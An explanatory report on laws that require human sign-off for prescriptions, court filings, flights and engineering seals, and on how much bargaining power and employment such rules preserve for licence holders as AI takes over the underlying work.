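# Legally required human sign-off and whether it keeps people essential as AI improves

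## What is a legal sign-off requirement, and how could it give people power?

A sign-off requirement is a legal rule that makes an act valid or lawful only if a qualified human performs it, approves it or answers for it. Such rules govern prescriptions, court filings, bridge designs and airline flights. Legislators and regulators wrote most of them before any machine could do the work, largely to keep untrained people from doing it badly. Now that AI can do a growing share of that work, the rules may also determine whether licence holders remain economically necessary, and whether they can still bargain over terms or refuse to take part.

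Prescription renewals in Utah show how such a rule works. In January 2026 the company Doctronic began offering them through an AI chatbot. A patient confirms their identity on a website and answers questions about their medicines and medical history, while the software looks up the existing prescription in a national pharmacy database, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). The software also screens for new side effects, drug interactions and allergies, and passes complicated cases to a doctor. If it finds no problem, it prepares a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. In the programme's first phase, a licensed physician must review and approve each renewal before it goes to a pharmacy, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026).

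The software does most of the work here, and the physician's approval may take very little time. But a recommendation becomes a prescription only with that approval, because state and federal laws let only licensed professionals prescribe. Doctronic's *Is an AI Doctor Allowed to Write Prescriptions?* (2026) describes the same arrangement in the company's ordinary service, where the AI recommends a treatment and a physician decides whether to prescribe it. Utah has gone further by granting Doctronic a regulatory waiver, a time-limited agreement not to enforce named rules against a company while it tests a product. Later phases of the programme would let prescription renewals go out before any physician has seen them.

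Engineers call an arrangement like the one in the first phase a human in the loop, meaning that a person must take part in, or approve, a decision that a machine prepares. A company can choose to set up such an arrangement, to catch errors or reassure customers, and drop it when it no longer benefits the company, but a legal sign-off requirement makes it mandatory. A reserved act is a task that the law allows only holders of a given licence or office to perform. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), a panel of clinicians that advises the state, described overseeing refills as "a task reserved for properly licensed medical practitioners".

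### Five kinds of rule

Rinehart (2026), in *Human-by-Law*, an essay for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, sorts the rules that privilege humans into five kinds.

| What the rule settles | What it demands | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Who may act | Only licence holders may do the task | Land surveying |
| Where humans must be present | A minimum number of people on site | Two crew members on US freight trains |
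| Who decides | A human issues the decision, even if a machine recommends it | A doctor's final diagnosis |
| Who controls the machine | A person occupies the controls, even if automation does the steering | A pilot and copilot on a commercial airliner |
| Who bears responsibility | A named person or firm answers for the result | Corporate officers who certify regulatory filings |

Rinehart regards licensing as the strongest form of exclusion, since software cannot qualify for a licence. Licensing can also restrict people who don't consider themselves part of the profession. For example, a federal court in North Carolina upheld the state's restriction on drone operators, whose maps and models counted as unlicensed surveying.

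Staffing rules require a person to be present but leave fairly open what that person contributes. Some European countries run freight trains with a crew of one, so technology alone cannot explain why American trains have a second crew member. Legislators are still adding rules like this. Rhode Island requires grocery stores to keep one staffed checkout open for every three self-checkouts, and Rinehart counts seven states that passed laws in the past year requiring human involvement in insurance coverage or reimbursement decisions.

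A single act can fall under several of these headings. A prescription renewal in Utah needs a licence holder, who must also make the decision and take responsibility for it. The company must send every prescription under the licence of a physician who serves as prescriber of record, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The rules preserve very different amounts of human work. A staffing rule requires someone for a whole shift, an approval may take a minute, and certifying a company's filings occupies a few executives however large the company grows.

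According to Rinehart, people who need formal certification hold around a fifth of all jobs. The official figure is similar. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Certification and licensing status of the employed by occupation, 2024 annual averages*, 21.6 per cent of employed Americans, or about 35 million people, held a licence. Among managers and professionals, whose work is mostly the sort that AI does, the share was 30.5 per cent. Hartley and Kleiner (2026) compared 44 countries in *Analyzing Occupational Licensing Across Nations* and found that the licensed share varied widely, from roughly 14 per cent of workers in Denmark to more than 40 per cent in India and South Africa. In a shorter brief on the same research, Hartley and Kleiner (2026) report that the American share rose from about 5 per cent in the 1950s to roughly 25 per cent by the early 2000s. It appears to have stabilized since,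 according to the Minneapolis Fed's *What new data tell us about the growth of occupational licensure*.

A licence is only a rough proxy for a sign-off requirement. The count of licensed jobs includes cosmetologists, whose work no chatbot can do, and leaves out corporate officers and Rhode Island's checkout staff, whom the law requires but does not license. So "a fifth of jobs" gives a rough sense of scale, but it is not the share of workers whom the law protects from AI.

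### Why it matters that others need you

People have leverage when they can withhold cooperation that others need, which lets them win pay, terms or political concessions. Strikers use it openly. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that a less visible form of leverage is a large part of what keeps economies and governments responsive to ordinary people. Besides the explicit controls of voting and consumer choice, ordinary people have influence because firms and states have never been able to function without large numbers of them working, paying and complying.

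Wages give workers power over what the economy produces. Labour has received around 60 per cent of US national output for over a century, and workers spend that money on things they want, so firms make those things. Workers can also strike or avoid an industry they think is harmful. If AI can do the jobs, a harmful industry no longer has to persuade people to work in it, and most of the money that used to go to workers goes elsewhere.

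Kulveit and colleagues draw on the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that rulers developed more inclusive institutions because they relied on their populations for labour, taxes and soldiers. A government that wanted a motivated army and an educated workforce had reason to extend schooling and political rights. They also cite the political scientist Margaret Levi on how far tax collection and public order depend on voluntary compliance. Even dictators need police officers and soldiers, who can refuse an order or stand aside during a coup. By contrast, a rentier state, which lives mainly on income such as oil revenue, needs its citizens' taxes less and can buy the loyalty of the groups that matter to it. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to make ordinary states more like rentier states, as tax revenue comes increasingly from AI profits and machines take over policing, defence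 and administration.

The argument is plausible, but it rests on mechanisms and history, and nobody has measured how much citizens' political influence depends on their economic usefulness. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one through decades of large oil revenues. This may mean that good institutions already in place can survive a fall in the government's dependence on its citizens. It is hard to tell from any existing case how long they would survive a much larger fall.

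A sign-off requirement is a proposed exception to this loss of leverage, because it makes others depend on a person by law. A first-phase renewal in Utah must wait for a physician even if the software can judge it just as well. This is de jure power, which comes from law and institutions. Coal miners in 1900 also had de facto power, which comes from resources, force or the ability to disrupt, because there was no coal without them, regardless of the law. If an AI can do the physician's work, the physician loses most of this de facto power and is left mainly with the legal kind.

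The exception would also cover only some people, whereas Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with humans in general. A prescribing rule strengthens physicians but gives patients no bargaining power, and patients may pay more or wait longer because of it. Nearly four-fifths of American workers hold no licence.

### Four conditions

How much a signer can demand depends on the other side's outside option, which is what it can do without a deal. Suppose a company earns $30 on each renewal that a physician approves. If only one physician could sign, that physician could hold out for nearly all of the $30. If a second physician will sign for $2, the first can ask for little more than $2, even though the law still requires a signature. If lobbying for a waiver would cost the company $1 per renewal, even a profession whose members all acted together could not charge much more than $1 for long.

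A sign-off rule keeps people powerful only if people have to follow it in practice, few people can satisfy it, those few can refuse to sign, and it stays in force even when there is pressure to drop it. The evidence from medicine, law, aviation and elsewhere can be judged against these four conditions. A rule that meets only three may still protect patients or preserve some jobs, but it lets companies or governments get around the signer.

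A sign-off rule binds in practice when an act without the required human fails, because the pharmacist will not fill the prescription or the court will not accept the filing. The rule can break down through open violation or, less visibly, when approval becomes so minimal that the machine no longer depends on a person. The Utah office states that a physician signs and approves every refill "either directly or through the protocol that physicians set for the AI system". Under a protocol, a single decision by one physician can cover thousands of refills that the physician never sees. Rubber-stamping, which means approving output without examining it enough to catch errors, does similar damage because the signer is present for each case but contributes almost nothing to it.

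Licensing shuts out everyone without the qualification, but the bargaining power of those who have it depends on how many of them there are relative to the signatures companies need. Adam Oskowitz, a physician who co-founded Doctronic, told the Associated Press of a future in which AI takes over many routine tasks and doctors manage thousands more patients than they do today. In that future, there would be far more physicians than the required approvals called for, even if the law reserved prescribing to physicians as strictly as it does now. In corporate certification, by contrast, only a few officers can sign for a given company, but the company can replace them.

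Signers can have the legal power to refuse unsafe cases but little practical leverage over the arrangement they work under. In Utah's programme, each company employs the physician whose name appears on its AI-generated refills. That physician can reject an unsafe renewal, and is expected to. But if they rejected renewals as a bargaining tactic, their employer could hire someone else, and the first people to suffer would be patients left without their medicine.

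A sign-off requirement may also not last. In Utah, the professionals whom the rule had made necessary could not stop the state from setting it aside. The state's medical board learned of the Doctronic agreement only after the system was live. On 20 April 2026, 11 of its 14 members signed a letter calling for the state to suspend the programme immediately. Regulators declined the next day, saying that physicians were still reviewing every refill, and reminded the board that its role was advisory. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (Vaidya, 2026) reported that by October the state had approved three more healthcare pilots that could eventually operate without human review. This is only one state, and its waivers are temporary. A pilot runs for at most 12 months, with up to two 12-month extensions, and a permanent change needs the legislature or a formal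 rulemaking.

Kulveit and colleagues include mandated human oversight among their remedies, but they too expect measures of this type to serve mostly as stopgaps. They argue that the more value a restriction sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get around it, and that countries that keep such restrictions may lose ground to those that don't. If they are right, meeting the other three conditions makes a rule less durable. A strictly binding rule that requires sign-off from a scarce group of people who are free to refuse lets them charge far more than the machine costs, and a company or government would gain the difference by getting rid of the rule.

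## What does the law reserve for physicians, lawyers, pilots and engineers?

The protection a sign-off rule gives a licence holder depends on which part of the job the rule covers. Physicians, lawyers and engineers have long relied on secretaries, paralegals and drafters, and the law lets these unlicensed helpers prepare work that a licence holder then approves. Regulators who have issued guidance on AI have mostly treated it as another such helper. Aviation law, by contrast, requires airlines to keep two pilots in the cockpit, regardless of how little they have to do.

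### Physicians

State and federal law both reserve prescribing for licensed practitioners. Every US state's medical practice act forbids unlicensed people to diagnose or treat patients. The state's medical board can suspend or revoke a physician's licence, and prosecutors can charge anyone who practises without one. Under the federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a pharmacist may dispense certain drugs only on the prescription of a "practitioner licensed by law to administer such drug". That phrase largely lets the states decide who may prescribe. A bill in Congress, reproduced in AGORA's *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* (2025), would extend the phrase to some AI systems.

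Breaking the federal rule is a crime. In one case on Justia, an online law library, a jury convicted two people of selling a drug without a prescription, and the trial court sentenced them to a year on each count.

The rules are tighter for controlled drugs, such as opioids. Federal regulations, published online in the eCFR, make the practitioner responsible for proper prescribing and give the pharmacist a "corresponding responsibility". An order that falls outside ordinary treatment or authorised research does not count as a prescription. Both the person who issued it and a pharmacist who knowingly filled it can face penalties.

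Even for these drugs, a secretary or other agent may write out the prescription for the physician to sign, according to a pharmacy law text from Skyscape, a publisher of medical references. But the physician cannot delegate the authority to prescribe to an agent who lacks it under state law. Pharmacists had trouble verifying a physician's approval long before chatbots. When they phone about a refill, they often find it hard to tell whether the physician has authorised it or someone else in the office has agreed to it.

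Software can now do the secretary's part and much more. In Utah's renewal programme, the physician receives a finished order to accept or reject. Renewals are an easy case because the patient already has a diagnosis and a prescription. When an illness calls for a physical examination, people have more to do before anyone can sign.

### Lawyers

Bans on unauthorized practice forbid people without a licence from giving legal advice or representing others. American states did not always have them. Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, notes that in 1842 New Hampshire gave every citizen over 21 the right to practise law, and that Indiana's 1851 constitution extended the right to every voter. In Illinois, by contrast, the Supreme Court refused in *Robb v. Smith* (1841) to recognise a brief because an unlicensed agent of the plaintiff had signed it. Illinois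 courts can still punish unlicensed practice as contempt.

These bans exempt people who represent themselves, and AI has made self-representation much easier. Kalish cites two studies that flagged AI writing in more than 18 per cent of filings by people without lawyers, a share that has risen every year since ChatGPT's release. Medicine has no equivalent exemption, because patients cannot write their own prescriptions.

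A lawsuit in Chicago tests whether OpenAI breaks the law when ChatGPT helps people without a lawyer. Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim with the insurer Nippon Life in January 2024. A year later, Dela Torre's lawyer explained that the settlement barred reopening the case. According to Nippon, Dela Torre then showed the correspondence to ChatGPT, dismissed the lawyer and used the chatbot to write a motion to reopen. The ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license* reports that the complaint lists 21 motions, a subpoena and eight notices and statements in that case, followed by a new lawsuit. Nippon is suing OpenAI for interfering with the settlement, aiding abuse of the courts and practising law without a licence.

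Kalish thinks an unlicensed friend who gave the same help would plainly have broken the law. OpenAI replies that ChatGPT is not a lawyer and does not practise law, according to The Law Reporters' *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer’s Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice* (2026). It says ChatGPT is a tool that improves access to justice, and that it lacks the knowledge or intent that some of Nippon's claims require. Nippon answers that OpenAI is responsible for its own tool.

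Nippon's case against OpenAI was still pending in October 2026, and the result may not settle much for other companies. Illinois has a 1917 statute that bans corporations from providing legal services, which looks like the obvious one to use against OpenAI, but Nippon relied on an older act that legislators wrote for unlicensed individuals.

A New York bill would make the owner or operator of a chatbot liable for advice that only a licensed person may legally give. Users could sue for damages, and a notice that they were talking to an AI would not protect the company, according to the law firm Dechert. The bill went to the Senate Rules Committee in June 2026, according to LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025). Existing laws are milder. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) found that these laws commonly ban misrepresentations about licensed professional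 services. Under such a ban, a company can still let its chatbot give advice, as long as nobody presents the chatbot as a lawyer.

Different rules govern lawyers' own use of AI. Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires at least one attorney of record to sign every paper in a federal civil case, or the party if they have no lawyer. A court must strike an unsigned paper unless the attorney or party promptly signs it. By filing the paper, the signer certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry, that the legal arguments are not frivolous, and that the factual claims have evidence behind them or are likely to. Judges can sanction signers who break the rule, and have done so over citations that AI invented. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 574* (2026) describes a similar signature requirement in California's state courts.

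Rule 11 doesn't require the signer to have written any of the paper. California has now gone somewhat further with Senate Bill 574, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under the bill, an attorney "shall not delegate the practice of law" to generative AI (quoted in California Courts Newsroom, *California lawmakers pass bill governing lawyers' use of AI*, 2026), but may still use AI for assistance. The law firm Holland & Knight reads the permitted assistance as covering research, drafting and document review, according to Carolino's *California bill explicitly regulates attorneys’ generative AI use* (2026). Another firm, Farella Braun + Martel, expects the ban to do little to deter lawyers from using AI (*SB 574 Advances*, 2026).

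The bill's rule on citations is more demanding. It reserves a specific task for a human by requiring the attorney responsible for a filing to personally read and verify every authority it cites, whether the citation came from software, a paralegal or a junior colleague. The bill goes further for arbitrators, who decide disputes privately outside court, and bans them from delegating any part of their decision-making to generative AI. The American Arbitration Association, which opposed the bill, already offers an AI arbitrator for construction disputes, which it trained on more than 1,500 past decisions.

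### Garfield AI and the English approach

Lawyers have a narrower monopoly in England, where the Legal Services Act 2007 reserves a short list of activities, including the conduct of litigation, and leaves most general legal advice open to anyone. In spring 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, authorised Garfield.Law as the first firm to provide regulated legal services purely through AI. Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm* reports that Garfield helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 and guides them through the small claims process up to trial.

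The SRA holds named solicitors responsible for all of the system's outputs and for anything that goes wrong. The firm must carry insurance, as all regulated law firms must. Garfield takes a step only when the client approves it, and it cannot propose case law, because language models are especially prone to inventing it. The conditions the SRA announced include supervision and monitoring but do not require a solicitor to approve each document.

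Garfield still has a lawyer check every document that a language model helped create before it goes out, Young told Thomas (2026) in *Future of law*. A conventional rule-based program keeps overall control of the system, and Young says this greatly reduces errors. The lawyers now rarely change anything, and Young thinks the "human-in-the-loop might be more a risk factor than a benefit". Young has a commercial interest in that conclusion, and a low rate of corrections could also mean that the lawyers are missing mistakes. But if Young is right, the firm could stop checking each document and still have solicitors who answer for the results.

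In February 2026 the SRA authorised a second firm, LawFairy, which analyses visa and citizenship eligibility. Its software applies the immigration rules where they depend on objective criteria and flags cases that need human judgement. Under the English arrangement, a solicitor can be fully responsible for a case without having thought about it. Sönke Lund, who chairs an International Bar Association group on AI, told Thomas that existing complaints systems may be poorly prepared for disputes in which no individual lawyer exercised any judgement.

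### Pilots

For US airlines, the "minimum pilot crew is two pilots", according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), and the airline must designate one as pilot in command and the other as second in command. CustomsMobile, a website that tracks federal regulations, shows the same wording in force in February 2026. If a flight requires two functions that each need a certificate, one person can't meet the requirement by doing both at once. An airline therefore can't merge the two pilots' jobs just because software has made each of them easier. The Federal Aviation Administration enforces the rule and can fine an airline or suspend or revoke its operating certificate.

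In the United States, smaller commercial aircraft with ten or more passenger seats need a second in command, according to the eCFR's *Composition of flight crew*. The European Union also requires two pilots at the controls of commercial aircraft with ten or more passenger seats, and of every turbojet, according to EASA, its aviation safety agency. Under instrument flight rules or at night, the EU allows a pilot to fly alone only in a small turboprop. The International Civil Aviation Organization's worldwide standards similarly limit single-pilot flights in those conditions to small propeller aircraft.

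Regulators consider automation when they decide how many crew an aircraft design needs. The federal criteria include how far the aircraft's systems can isolate a failure without action by the crew, and the possibility that a pilot becomes incapacitated. But airlines must separately meet the two-pilot minimum, so they would still need two pilots for a highly automated aircraft that one person could fly.

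Conventional autopilots already do most of the routine flying on airliners, and manufacturers are developing systems that would let one pilot manage the cruise while the other rests. But as long as the current rule stands, American airlines must still put the same number of people in the cockpit.

### Engineers

An engineer's seal is a stamp, now often electronic, that a licensed engineer puts on a plan along with a signature. It shows building officials and clients that a qualified person is responsible for the design. The engineer must have been in responsible charge of the work, which broadly means directing it and having the authority to change or reject it. State licensing boards enforce this requirement. In North Carolina, for instance, discipline can include restricting an engineer's area of practice, ordering further education or requiring a new examination, according to ethics training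 slides from NCDOT (2026), the state's transportation department.

North Carolina bans licensed engineers from sealing any document unless they were in responsible charge of the work. The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors explains in its 2025 guidelines on AI that the engineer must be able to review, change and reject the work both during the project and at the end. An engineer who first sees an AI's design on the day of sealing would not meet this requirement.

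The Alabama Administrative Code's *Seal On Documents* also lets an engineer seal a document after reviewing it in enough depth to take responsibility for it, but only if another licensed engineer or surveyor prepared it. Since software holds no licence, review alone seems not to be enough for AI designs. An Alabama engineer would have to supervise the software's work as it developed, just as they would supervise an unlicensed drafter.

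Engineers can still delegate a lot under these rules. According to California's licensing board, BPELSG, the state's Professional Engineers Act recognises a "subordinate", who assists an engineer without taking responsible charge. Florida firms commonly send technical work to teams in other states or abroad, which is legal if a Florida engineer reviews, oversees and seals the result. Florida's board, FBPE, warns that electronic seals and remote work have raised the risk of engineers stamping drawings without meaningful oversight. A Florida engineer who supervises software is in much the same position as one who supervises a drafting office overseas.

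Software is already doing some of this work. The Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors' *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026) reports a noticeable national increase in the use of AI to generate plans and technical analyses. In Canada, the *Practice Guideline for the Use of AI in Professional Work* (2026) from PEGNL, the regulator for Newfoundland and Labrador, treats AI tools as already part of its members' practice.

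Licensing boards differ in how much they expect of an engineer who uses AI. The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors' *Policy Advisory Opinion Regarding The Use of Artificial Intelligence Software by Licensees* (2024) treats AI like any other software. Engineers should check that its output is complete and accurate, and should not use it for projects outside their existing competence. The board found its current rules adequate. Idaho's board circulated a national position statement that goes a little further by calling for independent checks and clear documentation, though Idaho has not made it law.

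North Carolina's guidelines are the most demanding of these. An engineer must control the data that goes into the AI, keep detailed records, and be able to reproduce the output without any AI program. The engineer does not have to redo the calculations, so the requirement protects engineering skill more than engineering hours. It may become hard to sustain if AI starts to produce sound designs by methods that no engineer could reproduce. North Carolina's engineers could not seal those designs under the present guidance, and developers would have a reason to press the board to relax it.

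### Drone maps as unlicensed surveying

The same North Carolina board told Michael Jones, a drone photographer from Goldsboro, to stop advertising and offering aerial maps without a surveyor's licence, Fortune (2024) reported. His business, 360 Virtual Drone Services, had no licence holder. The board has acted against at least half a dozen drone companies since 2018, according to the Institute for Justice, a libertarian law firm that represented Jones.

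State law's broad definition of land surveying includes "mapping, assembling, and interpreting reliable scientific measurements and information" about the earth's physical features, as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Drone Photographer Fails in Appeal of Surveyor Licensing Law* (2024). Jones argued that maps and 3D models are information, and that the First Amendment protects the right to create and share it. In May 2024 the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit ruled for the board. All three judges agreed that the law regulated conduct rather than speech, the Carolina Journal reported. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 20 April 2026, according to Law360's *360 Virtual Drone Services LLC v. Andrew Ritter*.

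AI companies could make much the same argument, since a chatbot's medical or legal advice is also information. The ruling suggests they may lose. But it binds only the federal courts in the Fourth Circuit's five states, and the Supreme Court can decline a case without endorsing the result. Judges could also decide that a conversation about a legal problem is closer to ordinary speech than a measured map is.

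The decision protects surveyors from companies that would bypass them, but a licensed surveyor may still use drones and mapping software to make a map and then seal it. A drone company can therefore stay in business by hiring a surveyor to take responsible charge of the work. The surveyor's bargaining power then depends on how much of that work the law requires a surveyor to do.

### Thinking, presence or approval

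The rules fall at different points between reserving a whole job and reserving its last step.

| Work | What a human must do | What the rule mainly reserves | What software may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribing | Issue the prescription | Final approval | Question the patient, check records, prepare the order |
| US court filings | Make a reasonable inquiry and sign | Final approval | Research and draft |
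| Court filings in California from 2027 | Also read every authority cited | Final approval and some of the thinking | Research and draft |
| English small debt claims through Garfield | Answer for the system's outputs | Responsibility | Prepare the claim and guide the client |
| Arbitration in California from 2027 | Make the decision | The thinking | Assist without taking over any of the decision |
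| Flying an airliner | Keep two pilots on the flight | Presence | Most routine flying |
| Engineering and surveying | Direct the work as it develops, then seal it | Supervision and final approval | Calculate, draw and analyse |

A rule that reserves only the final approval leaves most of the work open to automation because the earlier steps have no legal effect of their own. A draft prescription doesn't entitle a patient to a drug, and an unsigned motion doesn't require a court to rule. The law can therefore let anyone prepare these drafts and require a licence only to issue the prescription or file the motion. It allowed secretaries and paralegals to prepare them long before software could.

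Suppose a lawyer spends ten hours researching and writing a motion and one hour checking it. If software produces an equally good draft, the lawyer can spend just the hour checking it and still comply with Rule 11. The rule still requires a lawyer, but for only one of the original eleven hours. By contrast, a three-hour flight that requires two pilots takes at least six hours of pilots' time, however long the autopilot flies.

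## What is a required signature worth, and how many people does it employ?

If software cuts a lawyer's work on a motion from eleven hours to one, the lawyer may still be able to charge a lot for that hour, but the profession as a whole has far fewer hours to sell. The price of a signature depends on what the buyer could do without it, and the number of signers depends mainly on how many approvals the law requires and how long each one takes. A sign-off rule can therefore make a few signers rich while employing hardly anyone, or keep a large workforce busy at ordinary pay.

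### The most a signer can charge

A company will not pay more for a signature than the approved act is worth to it, or more than its cheapest outside option. Besides another local signer or a waiver, that could be a signer who lives abroad or a legal form that needs fewer signatures. The signer has a minimum price too, which covers their time and legal risk. The fee p therefore has to satisfy

r ≤ p ≤ min(V, a₁, a₂, …)

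where r is the signer's minimum, V is what the act is worth to the company, and each a is the cost of one alternative. Bargaining settles where in that range the fee falls.

Suppose a company handles one million prescription renewals a year and earns $25 on each before it pays a physician. Its alternatives might cost the following amounts, which are invented for illustration.

| Alternative | Cost per renewal |
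|---|---|
| Another local physician | $4.00 |
| A physician with a local licence who lives abroad | $3.00 |
| A two-year waiver | $2.00 |
| One physician's blanket protocol for all renewals | $0.50 |

The waiver figure assumes a lobbying campaign that costs $2 million and has an even chance of success. On average, the company would spend $4 million per waiver won, and each waiver would cover two million renewals.

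If all four alternatives are open, a physician who approves renewals one at a time can charge at most 50 cents. If the law forbids blanket protocols, the limit rises to $2. If the government also refuses to grant waivers, it rises to $3. Company size also matters, because a clinic with 100,000 renewals a year would pay $20 per renewal for the same waiver and would do better to pay the physician. A large AI company can also make a much more credible threat to get the rule changed.

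The lowest fee a signer will accept depends on what else they could do with the time. The Economist's *Occupational licensing blunts competition and boosts inequality* (2018) put the average American general practitioner's earnings at $252,000 a year. At 1,700 working hours a year, that is about $2.47 a minute. Physicians with plenty of other work at that rate would want roughly $2.50 for a one-minute approval, plus something for the legal risk. Competition among them should push the fee towards that level. If AI also took over much of their other work, they would accept less.

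Licensing raises fees by limiting the number of competitors. Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen, two finance professors, modelled what happens when anyone may enter a skilled profession. In their model, prices fall partly because customers allow for the risk of a bad provider and partly because more people offer the service (Simmons, 2018). They assume that customers can judge that risk reasonably well, which is doubtful for someone choosing a surgeon.

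Professions also partly control how many competitors they face. State licensing boards consist mostly of working members of the profession they regulate, as the law professor Rebecca Haw Allensworth explains in EIG's podcast interview *The Licensing Racket* (2025). Tennessee's board for alcohol and drug counsellors raised its supervised practice requirement from 1,500 hours to 3,000 and then 6,000, about as long as a medical residency. The state has only about 400 of these counsellors.

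Physicians are scarce too. The economics blog Conversable Economist (2026) quotes figures from Joshua Gottlieb and Sean Nicholson showing that the US population grew by 50 per cent between 1980 and 2025, while first-year places in traditional medical schools grew by 34 per cent. In 2025 there were 2.3 applicants for each place. The United States has 2.7 practising physicians per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 3.8 in the OECD's mostly rich member countries.

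### What licences add to pay

Economists have often measured how licences affect wages for whole jobs, but never the effect of a signature alone. Much of the older research used surveys, such as those of Morris Kleiner and Alan Krueger, to compare licensed people with unlicensed ones. That comparison can mislead because people who get licences might have earned more anyway.

Kleiner and Soltas (2022), in *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States*, instead compared the same occupation across states. Minnesota licenses dental assistants, for example, and neighbouring Wisconsin does not. They measured licensing by the share of workers in each state and occupation who held a licence, and adjusted for the overall level of licensing in that state and in that occupation. They estimate that moving an occupation from entirely unlicensed to entirely licensed raises wages by 15 per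 cent and hours per worker by 3 per cent, and reduces employment by 29 per cent.

Other estimates are similar. The economist Samuel Dodini compared workers on either side of state borders and found a premium of about 8 per cent, according to Reason's *Study Finds Occupational Licensing Laws Depress Wages in Other Industries*. In an international study, Hartley and Kleiner estimated it at 6 to 19 per cent, depending on the statistical specification.

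Part of this premium only repays workers for their training. Kleiner and Soltas calculate that the higher wage covers about 60 per cent of what the required training costs workers. People already in the job can often keep working without the new training, so they get the higher wage at no cost. This helps explain why they tend to support licensing even where it leaves later entrants worse off.

None of these estimates applies directly to physicians or lawyers, because every state licenses them and there is no unlicensed state for comparison. Kleiner and Soltas say their main results are uninformative about these professions. The premium may well be larger for them. The Economist cites research that found wage gains of 4 to 5 per cent for the lowest-paid 30 per cent of workers and 10 to 24 per cent for the highest-paid 30 per cent. It also cites a finding that doctors earn about 50 per cent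 more than people with similar education and experience in other fields, but that gap could reflect difficult or unpleasant work as well as licensing.

A licensed electrician can charge more because customers need someone to do the wiring and unlicensed people may not do it. Once software does the work and a person only approves it, the licence holder has much less to sell, and there is no reason to assume the old premium would carry over.

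### What nurses pay for a physician's agreement

American nurse practitioners offer a closer comparison. They have postgraduate training, and they diagnose patients and prescribe drugs, but in many states they may do so only under a collaborative agreement with a physician. *Restrictions to Care* (Styrsky, Matias and Cavanaugh, 2025) reports that 16 states required such an agreement permanently in 2025 and 17 others required one for the first years of practice. The brief was published by the Pacific Legal Foundation, which represents nurses in lawsuits against these rules. The physician provides legal permission for the nurse's clinical work, sometimes for a monthly fee.

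Debbie Varnam, a nurse practitioner in Shallotte, North Carolina, needed a doctor's approval to prescribe special shoes for diabetics. She told The Economist that she paid a doctor about $1,000 a month to review and sign her forms, and that he had similar arrangements with five other offices. If all six paid the same, he earned $72,000 a year from them, more than a quarter of an average general practitioner's income.

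The best survey of these fees is Martin and Alexander's *The Economic Burden and Practice Restrictions Associated With Collaborative Practice Agreements* (2019). Both work for the National Council of State Boards of Nursing and favour dropping the requirement. In autumn 2017 they surveyed 8,701 advanced practice nurses, most of them nurse practitioners, in 29 states that restricted their practice. One in five said that they or their employer paid a physician for the agreement. Among the few who paid a monthly fee themselves, the median was $500, the middle half paid between $200 and $1,000, and the highest fee was $4,167. Setting up an agreement cost an additional median of $650.

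The median fee of $500 a month is $1.67 per patient for a nurse who sees 15 patients a day, 20 days a month. A physician would need 42 agreements at that fee to earn an average general practitioner's income, so the signature is valuable as extra income, but most physicians could not live on it.

The pattern of who pays fits the bargaining logic. In nurse-run practices, 54 per cent of nurses reported a fee, compared with 18 per cent in large health systems and 10 per cent in physician-run practices. A hospital already employs physicians who can sign, whereas an independent nurse has to find one. A physician who owns a practice may profit directly from the nurse's work without charging separately for the agreement.

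The fee often buys little supervision. About half of the nurses met their physician in person at least once a month, and 57 per cent said the physician reviewed their medical records. Physicians were about as likely to charge experienced nurses as new ones, who presumably need more help. Still, the fee may also cover access to advice and a share of the legal risk.

Recent asking prices come from companies that arrange these agreements and have an interest in the market. DirectShifts' *NP Collaborative Practice Agreements* (2026) quotes $400 to $2,500 a month, with most deals between $500 and $1,200. *Nurse Practitioner Collaborative Agreements in North Carolina* (Turitzin, 2026) gives $600 to $950 a month. After the first six months, North Carolina requires only one meeting every six months, so a nurse paying $600 a month would spend $3,600 between meetings, and the physician's time can hardly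 account for all of it.

North Carolina sets no limit on how many nurses one physician can cover. Florida limits primary care physicians to four offices, which ought to make signers scarcer there, yet Turitzin's *Nurse Practitioner Collaborative Agreements in Florida* (2026) lists a similar price of $600 to $825. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that fees don't fall close to zero just because each physician is allowed to sign for many nurses. Finding a willing physician also takes effort. Nearly a third of nurses surveyed in 2017 had lost or had to change their supervisor, and some needed more than six months to find another.

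An AI company might get a much better price. If a physician would cover a whole automated service under one protocol for $500 a month, and the service handled a million renewals a year, each renewal would cost about 0.6 cents. A physician would surely ask for more, given the legal risk of a million prescriptions, but even a fee a hundred times higher would add up to only 60 cents per renewal.

### When states dropped the requirement

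A nurse who no longer needs an agreement can stop paying for one. It is unclear how far these fees fell after repeal, because researchers have studied its effects on wages, prices and access to care instead.

Kleiner, Marier and colleagues (2016), in *Relaxing Occupational Licensing Requirements*, found that nurse practitioners earn more and physicians earn less where nurses have more independence. The restrictions had therefore been raising physicians' earnings, whether through higher fees or through patients who had to see them. Kleiner and colleagues' 2014 working paper also linked limits on nurses' prescribing to longer hours for physicians and shorter hours for nurses. In insurance claims, stricter rules raised the price of a child's routine check-up by 3 to 16 per cent. The researchers found no corresponding effect on infant mortality or malpractice premiums, though these blunt measures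 might miss small differences in care.

The effect on nurses' careers was modest. Markowitz and Adams found that nurses worked more hours and were more often self-employed in states that didn't require physician oversight, but the requirement made little difference to many of their other work decisions.

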